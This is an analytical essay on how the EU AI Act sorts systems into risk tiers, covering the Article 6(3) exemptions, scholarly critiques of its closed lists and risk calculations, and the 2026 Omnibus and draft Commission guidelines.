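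Some Italian scholars dispute the Commission's broad reading. Burelli notes that the Act leaves member states room in several places, so its harmonisation may not be strictly "maximum", but she still considers the bill's original restrictions on AI in the courts incompatible with the Act. *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia*, an article on the Commission's requests, goes further and distinguishes operating an AI system from using its output. A lawyer who relies on an AI-written draft is using an output, and the article argues that the EU has no general power to regulate such use. On this view, the Commission's requests about health care, the professions and the courts were unfounded.

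The distinction would give a member state some room in the permit case. The state could regulate how much weight an official may give to a score, because that concerns the output. It could also require licensing offices to check all their decisions for discrimination, whether or not they use AI, since such a rule is not aimed at AI systems. A national duty to test the scoring tool itself for bias would be much riskier, because it would restrict the use of an AI system and the Act leaves such tests optional. The Commission would probably object, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

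## The case that the tiers do not measure risk

A permit-scoring tool and a spam filter are both in the minimal-risk tier, although the first could do far more harm. The legislators may have overlooked permits, but several legal scholars argue more generally that a system's tier depends on which list it appears on, and that the lists are a poor guide to how much harm it is likely to do. If they are right, "minimal risk" is the wrong name for the bottom tier, though leaving most of its systems alone may still be good policy.

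### Five questions instead of a pyramid

The European Commission writes on its page about the Act that the law "defines 4 levels of risk". Gil Gasiola argues that a pyramid cannot show how the Act sorts systems. He replaces it with a decision diagram, which comes down to five questions:

1. Does Article 5 list the practice? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does an exception apply? If none does, the Act bans the system. Some exceptions allow a practice that is still dangerous because its purpose is important enough, such as emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. Those systems are high-risk. Other exceptions only mark where the excessive danger ends, as with crime prediction that does not rely solely on profiling. For those, go to question 3.
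3. Is the system a product that needs a third-party check under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one? If so, it is high-risk and cannot be exempt.
4. Does Annex III list the use? If not, the system is minimal-risk.
5. Does the system pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it belongs to a separate level that Gasiola calls "non-high risk".

Article 50 does not appear in the diagram because its disclosure duties apply to a chatbot whatever the answers to the questions are. The Commission's pyramid does not include the separate level in question 5. An exempt system has some duties of its own, so it is not minimal-risk, but it has far fewer than a high-risk system.

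The Act does not specify what happens to a system that escapes a ban. Gasiola proposes moving such a system directly from question 2 to the high-risk level. This would change little at present because Annex III already covers emotion recognition and remote biometric identification.

In the diagram, only question 5 concerns the risk of an individual system, apart from some judgements about harm under Article 5, and a system that Annex III does not list never reaches that question. A provider can argue that a harmless tool should leave the high-risk level, but nobody has an equivalent way to argue that a dangerous tool should leave the minimal-risk tier. Gil Gasiola calls this "a significant loophole". The Commission can add a whole type of use to Annex III, but it has no procedure for a single dangerous product.

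### The exemption for harmless tools in listed areas

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption, so every system with a use listed in Annex III would have been high-risk. Parliament and the Council both wanted to add a second condition, that the system was also likely to pose a significant risk. The final Act presumes that a listed use is high-risk and lets the provider show otherwise under Article 6(3), if the system does one of four things:

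- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

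A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. The Commission also says that a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring a person to be involved in its use.

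The provider of an exempt system must document its assessment before launch, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" (recital 22) and keeps it, but removes two items from the information that providers must enter. Because of these duties, a program that finds duplicate files in a visa office requires more paperwork under the Act than a tool that scores applications for building permits.

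Lawyers disagree about whether the four conditions are the only grounds for an exemption. Gil Gasiola treats them as examples, which would let a provider argue that another kind of system also poses no significant risk. The European Commission considers the list exhaustive. In its view, a system that meets one condition can be exempt even though "certain risks might remain", and there is no separate assessment of its risk. The Commission has the better argument, because Article 6(6) gives it the power to add conditions, which would serve little purpose if the list were open.

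The Commission's reading also strengthens the case against the tiers. If the conditions in Article 6(3) are exhaustive, the provider only has to describe what the system does and never has to estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. Article 6(3) had looked like the one place where a system's own risk decided its classification.

### What critics say about the lists

Critics object that the Act relies on closed lists instead of case-by-case assessment. The lists include some harmless tools, such as software that polishes the language of an official's report, and the provider then has to prove that an exemption applies. They also omit some harmful tools, such as health apps that are not medical devices. The Act excludes military AI, so autonomous weapons are not in any tier.

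The lists rest on little evidence. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation. Parliament and the Council then added more practices and uses with little explanation. Article 7(2) sets criteria for changing Annex III, but critics have found no account of how anyone applied them to the original list.

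Scarce data does not make the lists arbitrary. It is clear without a survey that a wrongly refused asylum claim matters more than a lost newsletter. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem when the Act puts similar uses in different tiers, such as scoring applications for residence permits and for building permits.

Critics also complain that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. Under EU medical device law, a manufacturer can justify a remaining risk by showing that the device's benefits outweigh it. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument for, say, a diagnostic system that is more accurate than its rivals but harder to explain. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III, but only as one factor among several. The omission has the opposite effect in the minimal risk tier, where a useless system with some potential for harm is as lightly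 regulated as a useful one.

The legal scholars Yeung and Bygrave raised a more basic objection in a 2022 article on EU data protection law. They accept that violations of fundamental rights differ in scale and in how much blame they deserve, but deny that anyone can simply rank them from trivial to serious, because an act either violates a right or does not. On this view, a law that protects rights by sorting systems into levels of risk is based on a mistake.

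### How to calculate risk, and how to cheat

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reply that courts already grade violations of rights. The EU's Court of Justice considers how serious a restriction on a right is when deciding whether the restriction is proportionate. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Many rights have no price, but a series of rulings can show which harms the courts consider worse.

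The Act's definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and severity. The most familiar method is expected risk:

expected risk = the sum, over all possible harms E, of P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harm and s(E) is its severity. If a system has a 30% chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000 and a 70% chance of causing none, its expected risk is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300.

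This method can classify a system as minimal-risk even if it could cause a rare catastrophe. Suppose a regulator multiplies the yearly probability of a harm by its severity, and treats any system that scores above 0.05 as high-risk. A system with a 10% chance of a minor harm, with a severity of 1, scores 0.1 and is high-risk. A system with a one-in-100-million chance of a disaster, with a severity of one million, scores 0.01 and is minimal-risk.

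Multiplying probability by severity also requires more than a ranking of harms. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of a moderate harm and another has a 20% chance of a severe one. If moderate harm counts as 2 and severe harm as 3, the first system is riskier, by 1.0 to 0.6. If they count as 10 and 100, the second is riskier, by 20 to 5. Both scales put the harms in the same order, so court rulings that show only the order cannot settle which system is riskier. Yeung and Bygrave's objection therefore still counts against expected risk.

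Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act first considers how severe a harm could be, and considers its probability only if it is severe enough. For example, Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however unlikely it is to harm any particular passer-by. Annex III then lists uses that could do severe harm, and Article 6(3) exempts systems that are unlikely to do it. A regulator who started with probability would dismiss rare catastrophes before considering how severe they could be.

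A severity-first approach can overlook small harms that add up, and this weakness matters more for the minimal-risk tier. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. A regulator who judges the severity of each post separately would never go on to consider how many posts there are.

The probability of harm also depends on whether it is measured per use or per year. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone each time it is used, and is used 10 million times a year. The expected number of harms is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The provider can truthfully describe harm as extremely unlikely per use, even though a critic would be right to call it almost certain within the year.

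Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever calculation gives the most convenient result. A provider might report the risk per use instead of per year, or collect little data, observe no harm and conclude that the probability is zero. The researchers recommend requiring estimates under several definitions of probability. This would expose a selective choice of the per-use figure, but it might not stop a provider from concluding that the probability is zero if the data is still missing.

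How far providers can do this depends on whether the four conditions in Article 6(3) are exhaustive or only examples, which is disputed. If they are only examples, a provider can defend an exemption with a favourable risk calculation. If they are exhaustive, calculations are irrelevant, and providers are tempted to describe a system's task as narrower than it is.

Gasiola and colleagues also dispute the complaint about benefits. They read the tiers as the result of legislators weighing a system's possible harm against its purpose, and then the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. On this account, minimal-risk systems may carry real risks, which the legislators accepted because the burden of rules would outweigh their benefits. This is a fair description of the decision on spam filters, but it is less convincing for uses that the legislators never considered.

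### Why a list may still be better

Measuring risk properly would be expensive. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, it may involve going through billions of records, running simulations and tracing harms far beyond the first user, and small companies would struggle to pay for it. Some of the worst possible events have never happened, so there is no record to measure. Comparing a product with a list is much cheaper, and the bottom tier would lose its main advantage if every provider of a spam filter had to measure risk instead.

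A list should also be more predictable. The legal scholar Johanna Chamberlain, whom Gil Gasiola quotes, wanted the categories to be "as clear as possible as soon as possible" so that businesses could plan ahead. The Act has only partly achieved this, since the two German studies of business systems and startups both left some cases unclassified. Neither study tested how often two people would put the same system in different tiers. To find out, researchers would have to give the same systems to several lawyers or software tools and compare the answers.

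Even critics who deny that the Act is truly risk-based think the Commission can repair much of it. The Commission can issue guidelines, and it can change the uses in Annex III and the conditions in Article 6(3) through delegated acts, which amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. It needs concrete and reliable evidence to add a condition, and Parliament or the Council can block any delegated act within three months. Using these powers would make the lists more accurate and better supported, but it would not help the Commission catch new dangers any faster.

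### How the line moved in 2026

The Omnibus changed which AI systems in products count as high-risk by narrowing the definition of "safety component". In recital 7, the European Union explained that the old definition was unclear and could make more systems high-risk than the Act's approach justified. A system does not have a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product.

Lifts are among the products in Annex I. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone is a safety component, but software that learns when people use the lift and reduces their waiting time is not, because it only improves the lift's performance. The waiting-time software would also be a safety component if its failure could move the lift while the doors were open. This test depends on how dangerous a failure would be but not on how likely it is, which fits the severity-first reading.

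The new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need a third-party check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of the radio spectrum. A system inside such a product can drop from high-risk to minimal-risk without any change to its code.

The main development for Annex III is the set of draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 to help companies and authorities apply Article 6 consistently. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear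 to have done so by early December.

The draft includes these examples of systems that are not high-risk:

| System | Why it is not high-risk | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts school or university applications by the level applied for | Narrow procedural task | Judging whether applicants are suitable |
| Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Narrow procedural task | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
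| Shows benefits officials the relevant legal provisions | Preparatory task | Recommending a decision in a particular case |
| Detects money laundering for an accounting firm that must comply with EU law | The firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police | Running the system for the police |

The systems for school applications, visa documents and benefits officials are exempt under Article 6(3), so their providers must document and register them. The money-laundering detector is not among the law enforcement uses listed in Annex III. If no other listed use applies, it is in the minimal-risk tier and its provider does not have to document or register it.

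The European Commission also tries to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

In the money-laundering example, the system's tier can depend on who the analysis is for rather than on the harm a mistake could cause. A false alarm could lead the firm to report an innocent client or stop working for them. If the police asked the firm to run the same analysis for an investigation, the firm would be acting on their behalf and the system could be high-risk. The distinction has some basis, because the police can arrest people and an accounting firm cannot, but the police may receive the firm's report anyway.
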